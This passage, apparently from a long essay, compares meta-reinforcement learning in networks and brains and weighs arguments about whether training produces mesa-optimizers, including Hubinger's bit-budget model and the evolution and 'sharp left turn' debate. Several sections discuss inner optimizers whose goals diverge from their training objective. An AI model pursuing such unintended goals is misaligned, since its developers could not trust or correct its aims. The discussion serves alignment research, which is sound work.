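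The weights could not change, so the training algorithm cannot explain this improvement. The network must have kept track of the results in its activity. Wang and Kurth-Nelson call the effect meta-reinforcement learning, because one learning procedure has produced another.

The new procedure also suited the tasks the network had trained on. In one version of the bandit, the two probabilities always added to 1, so a loss on one machine was evidence for the other. Networks trained on this version found the better machine sooner.

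### Ten trials on two machines

A simplified bandit task shows how a network could learn through its activity alone. A player chooses between two slot machines, left and right. One pays out 75% of the time and the other 25%, but the player doesn't know which is which. The player keeps a score that starts at 0. After each play, the score goes up by 1 if the right machine pays or the left one doesn't, and down by 1 otherwise. The player chooses right if the score is positive and left if it is negative, and guesses if it is 0.

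A win on the right and a loss on the left are each three times as likely if the right machine is the better one (75% against 25%). Each point therefore triples the odds in favour of the right machine, so a score of *s* means odds of 3^*s* to 1. In this example, the right machine is better, but the left one happens to pay out first.

| Trial | Machine chosen | Result | Score afterwards | Chance that right is better |
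|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left (a guess) | Win | −1 | 25% |
| 2 | Left | Loss | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | Right (a guess) | Win | 1 | 75% |
| 4 | Right | Win | 2 | 90% |
| 5 | Right | Loss | 1 | 75% |
| 6 | Right | Win | 2 | 90% |
| 7 | Right | Win | 3 | 96% |
| 8 | Right | Win | 4 | 99% |
| 9 | Right | Loss | 3 | 96% |
| 10 | Right | Win | 4 | 99% |

A recurrent network could store this score as a level of activity that each result raises or lowers. Training would have to find weights that produce the right changes, but those weights could then stay the same for every new pair of machines.

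The table shows one possible procedure, which the researchers did not extract from their network. In a simulation of a monkey experiment, however, they found individual units that carried information such a procedure could use, including the last choice, the last reward and the current value of an option. Neurons in the monkeys' prefrontal cortex carried the same kinds of information.

In another simulation, the payout probabilities were stable for some periods and changed often in others. People adjust their expectations faster when payouts change often, and so did the network with frozen weights. Its adjustments from trial to trial were orders of magnitude faster than those of the algorithm that had trained it.

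### Dopamine as the trainer

Many neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, become more active when a reward is better than expected and less active when it is worse, much like the prediction error in the simulation. On the standard account, animals learn from reward because dopamine strengthens the connections that led to a rewarded action. But activity in the prefrontal cortex also tracks recent choices and rewards, as if this region had its own learning procedure.

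Wang and Kurth-Nelson propose that the first system trains the second. Over many related tasks, dopamine slowly adjusts the connections of the prefrontal cortex and the deeper structures linked to it. The activity of this prefrontal network then does the fast learning within each task.

They tested the idea by simulating six sets of findings from animals and people. One was an experiment that the psychologist Harry Harlow published in 1949. Harlow showed monkeys two unfamiliar objects, one of which covered food. The monkeys chose between the same two objects six times, with the positions shuffled, and then got a new pair. At first they took many trials to learn which object to pick. After long practice they needed only one, because they could tell from the result of their first choice whether to stay with that object or switch.

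The simulated version used pictures on a screen. After training, a network with frozen weights guessed on the first trial with new pictures and chose almost perfectly from the second trial on. Only 14 of the 50 networks reached this level. The task also required them to process images and keep facing the screen, so the others may have failed for reasons other than the rule. Still, the result shows that suitable training does not guarantee a fast inner learner.

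The model covers much less than the multiple-demand network. In most of the simulations, one undivided network represents the whole prefrontal cortex, and the parietal lobe has no counterpart. Each experiment also used separately trained networks, so no network had to learn tasks as different as arithmetic and colour naming. The model concerns learning from reward, and it doesn't help decide whether the multiple-demand network solves problems itself or routes information to other regions.

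### Tests in animals

The theory predicts that changes in prefrontal connections matter while an animal is learning how to learn, and that prefrontal activity matters afterwards. *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex* (Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues, 2023) tested both predictions in mice. The mice licked one of two spouts for water, and the better spout changed every 60 to 80 trials. Over weeks of training, they got better at using recent rewards to choose a spout.

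In five mice, the researchers used a light-sensitive protein to block the strengthening of connections in the orbitofrontal cortex after every choice. These mice learned the strategy more slowly than five control mice. Blocking the same process in mice that had already learned it had no detectable effect on their choices. But on trials when the researchers silenced orbitofrontal activity in expert mice, the mice largely stopped using their reward history and fell back on a habitual preference for one side.

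This is good evidence for the division between slow changes in connections and fast changes in activity. It doesn't show that dopamine does the training, because the experiment blocked the strengthening of connections without testing what drives it. The orbitofrontal cortex probably doesn't hold the only record of past rewards. The mice mostly went back to using their reward history on the trials after each silencing, which would be surprising if silencing had erased the only copy.

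Other studies disagree about what the orbitofrontal cortex contributes. *Inference-Based Decisions in a Hidden State Foraging Task* (2020) found that silencing it made mice stop inferring the hidden state of a foraging site and respond more directly to what they had just experienced. But Miller, Botvinick and colleagues (2022), in *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice*, conclude that its value signals help rats learn from outcomes rather than choose between options.

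*Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics* (Sun, Comrie and colleagues, 2026) tracked prefrontal activity in four rats as they learned a new rule about reward. The chance of food fell each time a rat returned to a port in the same patch, and recovered when the rat moved to another patch. Early in training, a reward shifted prefrontal activity towards staying. After the rats had learned the rule, activity shifted towards leaving even after a reward. In three of the four rats, the neural estimate of a patch's value also recovered more strongly when the rat returned, before it knew whether it would find food. The prefrontal cortex therefore updated values differently after learning, as the theory predicts, but the study did not examine the connections that might have caused the change.

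The most serious challenge concerns dopamine. In *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*, Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton (2024) trained mice to choose left or right. Each choice usually led to one of two reward ports and occasionally to the other. Rewards strongly affected the next choice, but artificially activating or inhibiting dopamine neurons when the mice learned the outcome had no detectable effect on that choice. The manipulation worked, because activating the same neurons just after the mice chose left or right made them more likely to repeat that choice.

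This result fits well with the theory's claim that prefrontal activity does the fast learning, because a reward can then change the next choice without dopamine first changing any connections. But in one version of the simulation, dopamine also carries information about recent rewards to the prefrontal network. The mouse result is evidence against dopamine having that role in every task.

Blanco-Pozo and colleagues also built a rival model that reproduced their main findings. In both models, slow training produces fast learning through activity. But in the rival model, the cortical network learns to predict what the animal will observe next, as a language model learns to predict the next word. Only a separate network, which represents the basal ganglia, learns from reward which action to take.

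### The 2020 debate about learned optimization

In 2020 Adam Scholl opened an online discussion among AI safety researchers by describing the DeepMind result as a relatively clear example of mesa-optimization. The inner learning procedure appeared, without anyone setting out to build it, when a system with memory learned from reward on a series of related tasks. Many future AI systems might meet those conditions. Scholl took this as tentative evidence that training tends to produce learned optimizers.

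Rohin Shah objected that basic reinforcement learning theory predicts the result. A network that starts each game without information about which machine is better can do well only if its choices depend on what has happened so far, just as the moves of a program playing the video game Pong have to depend on where the ball is. Shah was willing to call the network's behaviour a learning algorithm, but didn't think the result should make anyone expect learned optimization more. Evan Hubinger agreed that the result was not new evidence, because it didn't reveal the network's internal structure.

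Scholl replied that the researchers had presented the effect as a new finding, although most of them had published on machine learning. Shah couldn't explain this, but noted that the researchers were writing for neuroscientists, who might have found the effect surprising. Scholl also said that Hubinger and colleagues had described this line of research as closer than any other at the time to producing mesa-optimizers. That doesn't contradict Hubinger's later view, since the research could have come closest and still not produced any.

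Shah was right that the improvement was predictable, which makes it weak evidence about what other kinds of training will produce. But it could still be an example of learned optimization, depending on how the network makes its choices.

Steven Byrnes objected instead to the comparison with the brain. In learned optimization, the training process discovers the inner algorithm. Byrnes thinks the brain's cortex starts with a built-in algorithm for learning and planning, while older parts of the brain monitor it and send it rewards throughout life. He calls this a "steered optimizer". For example, when someone tries a new food and loves it, the reward gives them the goal of eating it again, and they may make elaborate plans to do so.

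A steered optimizer can also come to pursue goals that its reward system would not favour. For example, a person might refuse to try a drug because they expect to enjoy it and become addicted. They avoid the reward because it would change their current goals.

Scholl replied that the simulated network had kept learning after the outer system stopped sending it a reward signal, so constant steering might not be necessary. However, freezing the weights stopped only the training algorithm. The network still received each reward as an input, and could not have learned which machine was better without it. The simulation shows that an inner learner can work without further changes to its weights, but not that it can work without rewards.

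### Whether the network searches for reward

The frozen network learns within a task, but a system can learn without the search or the explicit objective that the 2019 definition of an optimizer requires. The player in the ten-trial example learns which machine is better by adding or subtracting 1 and checking whether the total is positive, without comparing plans or predicting the result of either choice.

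Defenders of the stronger reading replied that such networks do more than repeat whatever won last time, because they can learn to summarise the evidence almost as well as an ideal statistician. But the ten-trial score is an ideal summary for its simplified bandit, and it involves no search. *Selection vs Control* argues that people use "optimizer" for both selection, which evaluates candidates, and control, which steers towards a result as a thermostat does, and that the 2019 definition covers only selection. The score procedure is closer to control.

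Better evidence for search might come from the two-step task, which Wang and Kurth-Nelson also simulated. Suppose going left usually leads to the upper port and going right to the lower one. An animal goes left, ends up at the lower port by chance and finds a reward. An animal that simply repeats rewarded actions would go left again, but one that plans ahead would go right, because that usually leads to the lower port. The trained network behaved like the animal that plans ahead.

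However, the network could have done this without planning. It might have learned to treat a reward at the lower port as a sign that the lower port is currently better, and to go right whenever it is. The rival model from the mouse study works this way, repeating or changing its first choice in the same pattern as a planner without predicting where each option would lead. The network's behaviour on this task therefore can't show that it plans.

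The evidence for an explicit objective is also incomplete. The network has an output that estimates future reward, but the researchers added it to calculate prediction errors during training. In most of the simulations, this output has no effect on choices once the weights are frozen, because a separate output selects the action. But the units that feed both outputs carry information about value, which the network may use to choose actions.

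In the version where dopamine carries reward information to the network, the researchers artificially raised the prediction-error signal when a risky option gave no reward. The network then chose that option more often. We would expect this if reward were the network's objective, but adding a false win to the score in the ten-trial example would have the same effect. A stronger test would be to find activity that represents each option's expected reward before the network chooses, alter the estimate for one option, and see whether the choice changes to match.

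## The argument that varied tasks favour a general optimizer

Experiments have not settled whether trained networks search for good actions, but Hubinger and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect that some will. They argue that the more varied the tasks are, the more training favours networks that can search.

A short set of rules gives perfect play in tic-tac-toe, so it doesn't need search, but chess has too many positions for such rules. When Hubinger and colleagues wrote in 2019, the best chess and Go programs used a search that engineers had built in, guided by learned judgements. Such a search only has to find a good move for the current position, while a fixed rule has to work in every position where it applies.

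### A budget for tuning and search

Hubinger and colleagues measure optimization in bits. Each bit halves the number of candidate policies (rules for choosing actions), so ten bits are enough to pick one out of 1,024. In their model, training has a budget of *P* bits, roughly proportional to the number of training steps. The environment consists of *N* instances, each of which needs a completely different policy.

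Training can use its budget to tune the network's response to each instance, or to build a search that the network runs when it meets one. A search that contributes *x* bits costs *f*(*x*) bits to build. Training spreads the rest of the budget evenly over the *N* instances, so the total for each instance is

(*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*.

In the model, training finds the *x* that maximizes this total. As *N* grows, each instance gets a smaller share of the tuning, because tuning for one instance doesn't help with the others. The same search works on every instance, so it still contributes *x* to each.

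Hubinger and colleagues give no formula for *f*(*x*). As an illustration, let *P* be 1,000 and *f*(*x*) be *x*², so that each further bit of search uses more of the budget than the last. Increasing *x* by a small amount then uses about 2*x* times that amount of the budget, which reduces the tuning for each instance by 2*x*/*N* times that amount. More search is worthwhile until 2*x*/*N* reaches 1, so the best value of *x* is *N*/2, if the budget allows it.

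| Instances (*N*) | Search (*x*) | Cost of search | Tuning per instance | Total per instance | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 25 | 97.5 | 102.5 | 100 |
| 40 | 20 | 400 | 15 | 35 | 25 |
| 100 | 31.6 | 1,000 | 0 | 31.6 | 10 |

With 100 instances, the best value would be 50 bits, but that much search would use 2,500. The budget allows at most 31.6 bits, and searching that much leaves nothing for tuning.

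Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model, and its result depends on how search gets started. Suppose that any search uses a fixed number of bits to get started, in addition to *x*². With 10 instances, search adds only 2.5 bits to each, or 25 in total, so it isn't worthwhile if the fixed amount is above 25. With 40 instances, the limit is 400. Even when search would be worthwhile, training might never find it, because gradient descent changes a network in small steps that each reduce error, and a partly built search algorithm may not reduce error at all.

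Another assumption in the model is that building a search takes the same amount of work regardless of the number of instances, because a search algorithm looks much the same wherever it runs. This is only partly true, since a search over chess moves has to predict the opponent's reply, while a search over things to say has to predict how a listener will react. If every new kind of task needs its own predictions, building a search takes more work as tasks become more varied.

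### When tasks share a solution

The argument depends heavily on assuming that every instance needs a different policy. Hubinger and colleagues admit that *N*, the number of instances, is somewhat vague, since an environment can be divided into instances at more than one level. Evidence from the human brain suggests that many apparently different instances share a solution. The same few regions respond to nearly all of the thousands of faces a person sees, and the same language network responds to nearly all of the new sentences they hear.

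Two extensions of the model, neither in the original paper, show how much this matters. Suppose first that 100 instances fall into 10 families, and that one policy works for every member of a family. Training then has to tune only 10 policies, so *N* is effectively 10. The best amount of search falls from 31.6 bits to 5, and tuning supplies the other 97.5 of the 102.5 bits for each instance. Tuned specialists again do better, although there are still 100 instances.

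Artificial networks also learn solutions that work for several tasks. Driscoll's networks used the same ring of fixed points for different memory tasks, and the 46 tasks that Han's team gave to language models fell roughly into four groups. A long list of training tasks can therefore overstate how strongly training favours search. The cook's missing buttermilk is a better example of a problem that needs its own solution, and the multiple-demand network is most active on such problems.

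The other extension concerns how often each task comes up. The original model maximizes the worst performance on any instance, so a rare task counts as much as a common one. Ordinary training reduces average error, which gives common tasks more weight.

Suppose that five common tasks make up 90% of the training examples and 100 rare tasks share the other 10%. Each task needs a different policy, and 100 bits are enough to do any one of them perfectly. The limit is still 1,000 bits, and a search that contributes *x* bits still uses *x*² of them. The best plan is to use 625 bits on a search that contributes 25, then use the remaining 375 to add 75 bits of tuning to each common task.

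| Plan | Bits for each common task | Bits for each rare task | Average over all examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning only | 100 | 5 | 90.5 |
| Search only | 31.6 | 31.6 | 31.6 |
| Best mix | 100 | 25 | 92.5 |

The best network has specialized processes for the common tasks and a weaker general search for the rest, which resembles the mix in the brain. The rare tasks get five times as many bits as they would from tuning alone, but the average rises by only 2 bits. Training may therefore only weakly favour a general search when few examples need one.

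In this version, the network still uses its search for part of each common task. If search is slow and common tasks need fast answers, training can use 500 bits to tune the network fully for those five tasks and the other 500 for a search that contributes 22.4. The division of labour would then be closer to the pattern in the practice studies, in which frontal and parietal activity tends to fall as a task becomes familiar.

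However, the formula allows *x* to come from any process that training builds once and the network uses on every instance, not only from search. A router that combines existing specialists in new ways would qualify, as would the score in the ten-trial slot-machine game. The model gives a reason to expect something domain-general when tasks are varied enough, but showing that this general process is an optimizer requires a further argument.

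### Short descriptions and human behaviour

Hubinger and colleagues offer a separate argument that applies even when tasks vary little. Training tends to favour simple networks, and a short search procedure can produce complicated behaviour. Storing a route through a maze with 1,000 junctions, each with two ways to turn, takes 1,000 bits, while a general method for finding a path is the same length for any maze. If the maze is long enough, the method is simpler to learn, even if the network only ever sees that one maze.

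Following a stored route is faster than searching for one, though. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect that penalizing the length of a network's description will favour learned optimization, while penalizing its running time will discourage it.

Predicting people may also encourage search. People often choose by comparing the likely results of their actions, so a network that predicts them may have to reason about optimization. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that the network could then use the same mechanisms to do its own optimization. This could apply to language models, since they learn to predict human-written text. But working out which move a character in a story would choose is different from using search to decide what to write.

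### Two ways to compare brains with training

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate their model with evolution. In their account, natural selection tuned the behaviour of plants directly, and this behaviour had to be simple because plants face so many different conditions. Animals with nervous systems can do some of the optimizing themselves, using information about their immediate surroundings. Humans do so much of it that they can handle tasks their ancestors never faced, such as building computers.

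In this analogy, evolution's objective is genetic fitness, which is roughly the success of an organism's genes in later generations. People's goals include food, comfort and company. Pursuing these goals usually served fitness in the past, but a person may now pursue them and decide not to have children.

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), Steven Byrnes proposed a different comparison. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a person's.) In his comparison, the genome corresponds to the program that engineers write for training and running a network, so the engineers take the place of evolution. Learning during a person's life corresponds to training, and the way an adult thinks and acts corresponds to the trained network.

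The choice changes what counts as tuning and what counts as search in the model.

| Part of the model | If evolution is the training process | If lifetime learning is the training process |
|---|---|---|
| Base optimizer | Natural selection | The brain's learning rules |
| Tuned responses | Reflexes and instincts | Practised skills, such as reading |
| Work done by the trained system itself | All learning and planning during life | Solving a problem at the time it comes up |

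How we classify the visual word form area depends on which process we treat as the base optimizer. Evolution could not have tuned the area for reading, so if evolution is the base optimizer, the inner learner produced the area's skill. If lifetime learning is the base optimizer, the area is a tuned specialist, like the face units in a trained network. The brain's mix of specialists and a general system therefore resembles the model's mix of tuning and search mainly when we treat lifetime learning as the base optimizer.

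Evolution produced brains that can plan, which shows that an optimization process can produce another optimizer. This doesn't show that learning during life does the same, because genes may supply the basic machinery for planning, as Byrnes believes. An argument that uses evolution to show that training can produce optimizers, and then treats the multiple-demand network as the optimizer that training produced, switches from comparing training with evolution to comparing it with learning during life.

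Neither comparison makes the multiple-demand network a mesa-optimizer, because Hubinger and colleagues use the term only for a whole network. In the model, *x* measures how much optimizing the network does as a whole. The parts of a search may also be in different places. To choose a substitute for buttermilk, a cook needs a goal, some candidates from memory, a prediction of how each would affect the batter, and a way to compare them. The multiple-demand network might handle the comparison while other regions supply the rest, or it might only keep the steps in order.

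A network could therefore be an optimizer without having anything like a multiple-demand network, or have a domain-general part without being an optimizer.

### The genome as a narrow channel

Evolution selects DNA, which influences the strength of each connection in the brain only indirectly. Byrnes estimates that the human genome contains less than 1 gigabyte of information, while the neocortex (most of the brain's folded outer layer) has more than 100 trillion connections. After a reader's correction, he added that the number of connections is a poor measure of stored information, because a perfectly regular grid of them would store none. He still thinks people learn almost all their knowledge during life.

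A way of finding good behaviour can be specified much more briefly than the behaviour itself, so Hubinger and colleagues think the genome's limited capacity may have favoured optimizers in the brain. Gradient descent has no such bottleneck, since it adjusts every weight directly. The largest model that Han's team studied had 123 billion weights, which would take up 246 gigabytes at two bytes each, or about 250 times Byrnes's upper limit for the genome. This difference makes learned optimization less likely in artificial networks than the human example suggests, but some pressure towards it remains because every network has a limited size and training tends to favour simple solutions.

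Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argues that the channel also limits what kind of thing genes can specify. In *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), he points out that nobody can say in advance which units of an untrained network will come to represent trees. Similarly, each brain has to learn an idea such as death and may store it in a different place, so genes probably can't specify a detector for the thought of dying. They could specify a simple detector for cute faces, because signals from the eye arrive at predictable locations. Turner concludes that genes mostly supply fairly simple machinery, including the brain's general learning systems.

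Some readers disagreed. One pointed out that animals had circuits for regulating hunger and other bodily needs long before they had a neocortex, so genes could attach goals to those circuits without finding a learned concept. Another suggested that a crude innate detector could guide early learning until a better, learned one took over, much as a newly hatched bird learns to follow its parent. In both accounts, genes influence learned goals indirectly. Both also fit the proposal that newborns' interest in faces helps the cortex develop face regions.

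*The heritability of human values* criticizes Turner's view using behaviour genetics, which studies how genes contribute to differences between people. But genes could affect people's values by changing what they find rewarding or how quickly they learn, without specifying the values themselves, so we can't infer from inherited differences how much of the brain's organization is present at birth.

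### Energy, continued learning and time to think

The need to limit wiring mainly affects where a process is located in the brain. Simulations suggest that it makes cells with the same function more likely to group together, so a general system might be easier to see in a brain than in an artificial network. Limiting wiring doesn't clearly make that system more or less likely to search.

Energy probably affects how much the brain searches. Comparing many options takes longer than giving a practised response, so a limited energy supply should favour specialised systems for common tasks. Standard artificial networks don't face this pressure unless developers reward short answers. If they do, a network can do better by storing a response than by working it out.

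The effect of continued learning is harder to judge. A person who solves a new problem can remember the solution and later turn it into a habit, so the brain doesn't have to repeat the search. A network with frozen weights has to handle anything new through its activity. In the model, a new instance gets no tuning. The network trained on 10 instances would apply 5 bits of search to an eleventh, while the one trained on 100 would apply 31.6 bits to its next instance. Frozen weights therefore make an inner optimizer more useful, but training produces one only if it also helps during training.

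Byrnes doubts that training will often produce a general optimizer. Suppose developers want a network that can read a biology textbook and answer questions about it. The network can succeed by learning from the book while it reads, or by already knowing biology when it starts. The more biology it knows, the less it gains from being able to learn. The human genome, by contrast, is too small to hold a textbook, so evolution had to produce brains that learn.

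Byrnes also thinks developers will find it easier to keep running the original training algorithm than to make it discover a second learning algorithm. He argues that engineers can design learning algorithms themselves because these work by fairly simple principles, and that trying out millions of them automatically is impractical because each takes a lot of computation to run. Hubinger and colleagues agree that building in a search may reduce the benefit of learning one. But Byrnes acknowledges that training had already given the language model GPT-3 a limited ability to learn from its prompt, which nobody had designed.

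Recurrence makes search easier because a system can store a partial result and return to it. The brain is highly recurrent and can spend minutes on a problem. A network that has to answer after a fixed number of layers can do only as many sequential steps as those layers allow. If this limited search to 10 bits in the illustration with 100 instances, training would use the other 900 bits of its budget for tuning. Each instance would then get 9 bits from tuning and 10 from search, instead of 31.6 from search alone.

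On this point alone, brains should search more than networks that answer immediately. The difference is smaller for language models that write out their reasoning, because the text works as a memory and gives them more steps. Such a model may use those steps to compare options or just to follow a familiar procedure.

### The dispute over evolution

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent writers on AI risk, rely much more heavily on evolution than Hubinger and colleagues do. According to *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent*, evolution is their main argument that current training methods cannot give AI systems the goals their developers want. Natural selection favoured fitness alone, but people use condoms to avoid having children. Soares argues that this mismatch mattered little until humans became able to reason and invent, and that AI systems may go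 through a similar change, which he calls a "sharp left turn". Their abilities would suddenly extend to new situations, but their apparent good behaviour would not.

The alignment researcher Quintin Pope rejects the comparison in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). He estimates that if a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies. Once humans could pass even a ten-thousandth of their learning to the next generation, culture could advance about 100,000 times as fast as evolution. Pope sees no similar waste in AI training, where developers use most of their computation to train one large network and keep the result.

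The tuning budget in the model is also a reason to expect less learned optimization from training than from evolution. Evolution had very few steps compared with the learning inside each brain, so its budget was tiny and most of the optimization had to happen within the brain. Gradient descent has a far larger budget and can tune many specialists directly.

*We don't understand what happened with culture enough* replies that Pope's account is misleading about evolutionary history. Pope does overstate the contrast between humans and other animals, since young songbirds learn their songs from older birds. But this weakens his explanation of why human abilities grew so quickly more than it weakens his point that evolution and gradient descent divide the work differently.

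Pope also disputes the lesson about goals. He argues that people today learned their values in the modern world, not on the ancient savanna, so ancient and modern humans are like two networks trained on different data. On this view, people's use of condoms isn't evidence of how a single trained network will behave when its surroundings change.

Supporters of the evolutionary comparison can accept this and still use it as an existence proof, because evolution did not give people its own objective. Simplicia, a character in the fictional dialogue *The Standard Analogy*, answers that engineers train networks for very specific tasks all the time. This is good evidence that training can produce the intended behaviour, but weaker evidence about internal objectives, since a network that seeks red things and one that seeks doors behave alike until the doors are no longer red.

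Byrnes returned to the dispute in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025). He agrees with Pope that evolution is too unlike AI training to support detailed predictions, but accepts it as an example of what learning algorithms can do. He replaces the analogy with a story about a designer called Ev, who gave humans a learning algorithm and a set of drives 100,000 years ago, then left them alone. The drives worked well at the time, but Ev returns to find people playing video games and taking drugs to reduce their appetite. Byrnes thinks the developers of AI systems that keep learning may be surprised in the same way, even if they choose the systems' drives carefully. Ev's absence matters a great deal, though, because developers can watch their systems and correct them.

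Turner, Pope and Byrnes all think that lifetime learning is a better guide to AI than evolution. One practical reason to agree is that human intelligence evolved only once, whereas scientists can observe and experiment on learning in living people. Byrnes describes a cortex that learns and older parts of the brain that steer it. An essay in Asterisk calls these the learning and steering subsystems, and places the steering subsystem, which is mostly innate, in the hypothalamus and brainstem. It cites a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues that found an unusually large share of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This would be expected if evolution put most of its detailed instructions there, but it doesn't show that those cells guide learning as Byrnes proposes.

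The multiple-demand network and most of the specialized regions in this comparison lie in the cortex, so they belong largely to Byrnes's learning subsystem. His division therefore does not match the one between domain-general and domain-specific systems. On his account, a person's goals would come partly from outside both the network and the specialized regions, which is another reason not to expect a complete optimizer inside the network.

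The *Asterisk* essay also accepts that Byrnes's account has little relevance to AI safety if large language models can become generally intelligent without continued learning or a built-in model of the world. Evidence from the brain is most useful for predicting AI systems that learn as brains do, and developers may never need to build such systems.
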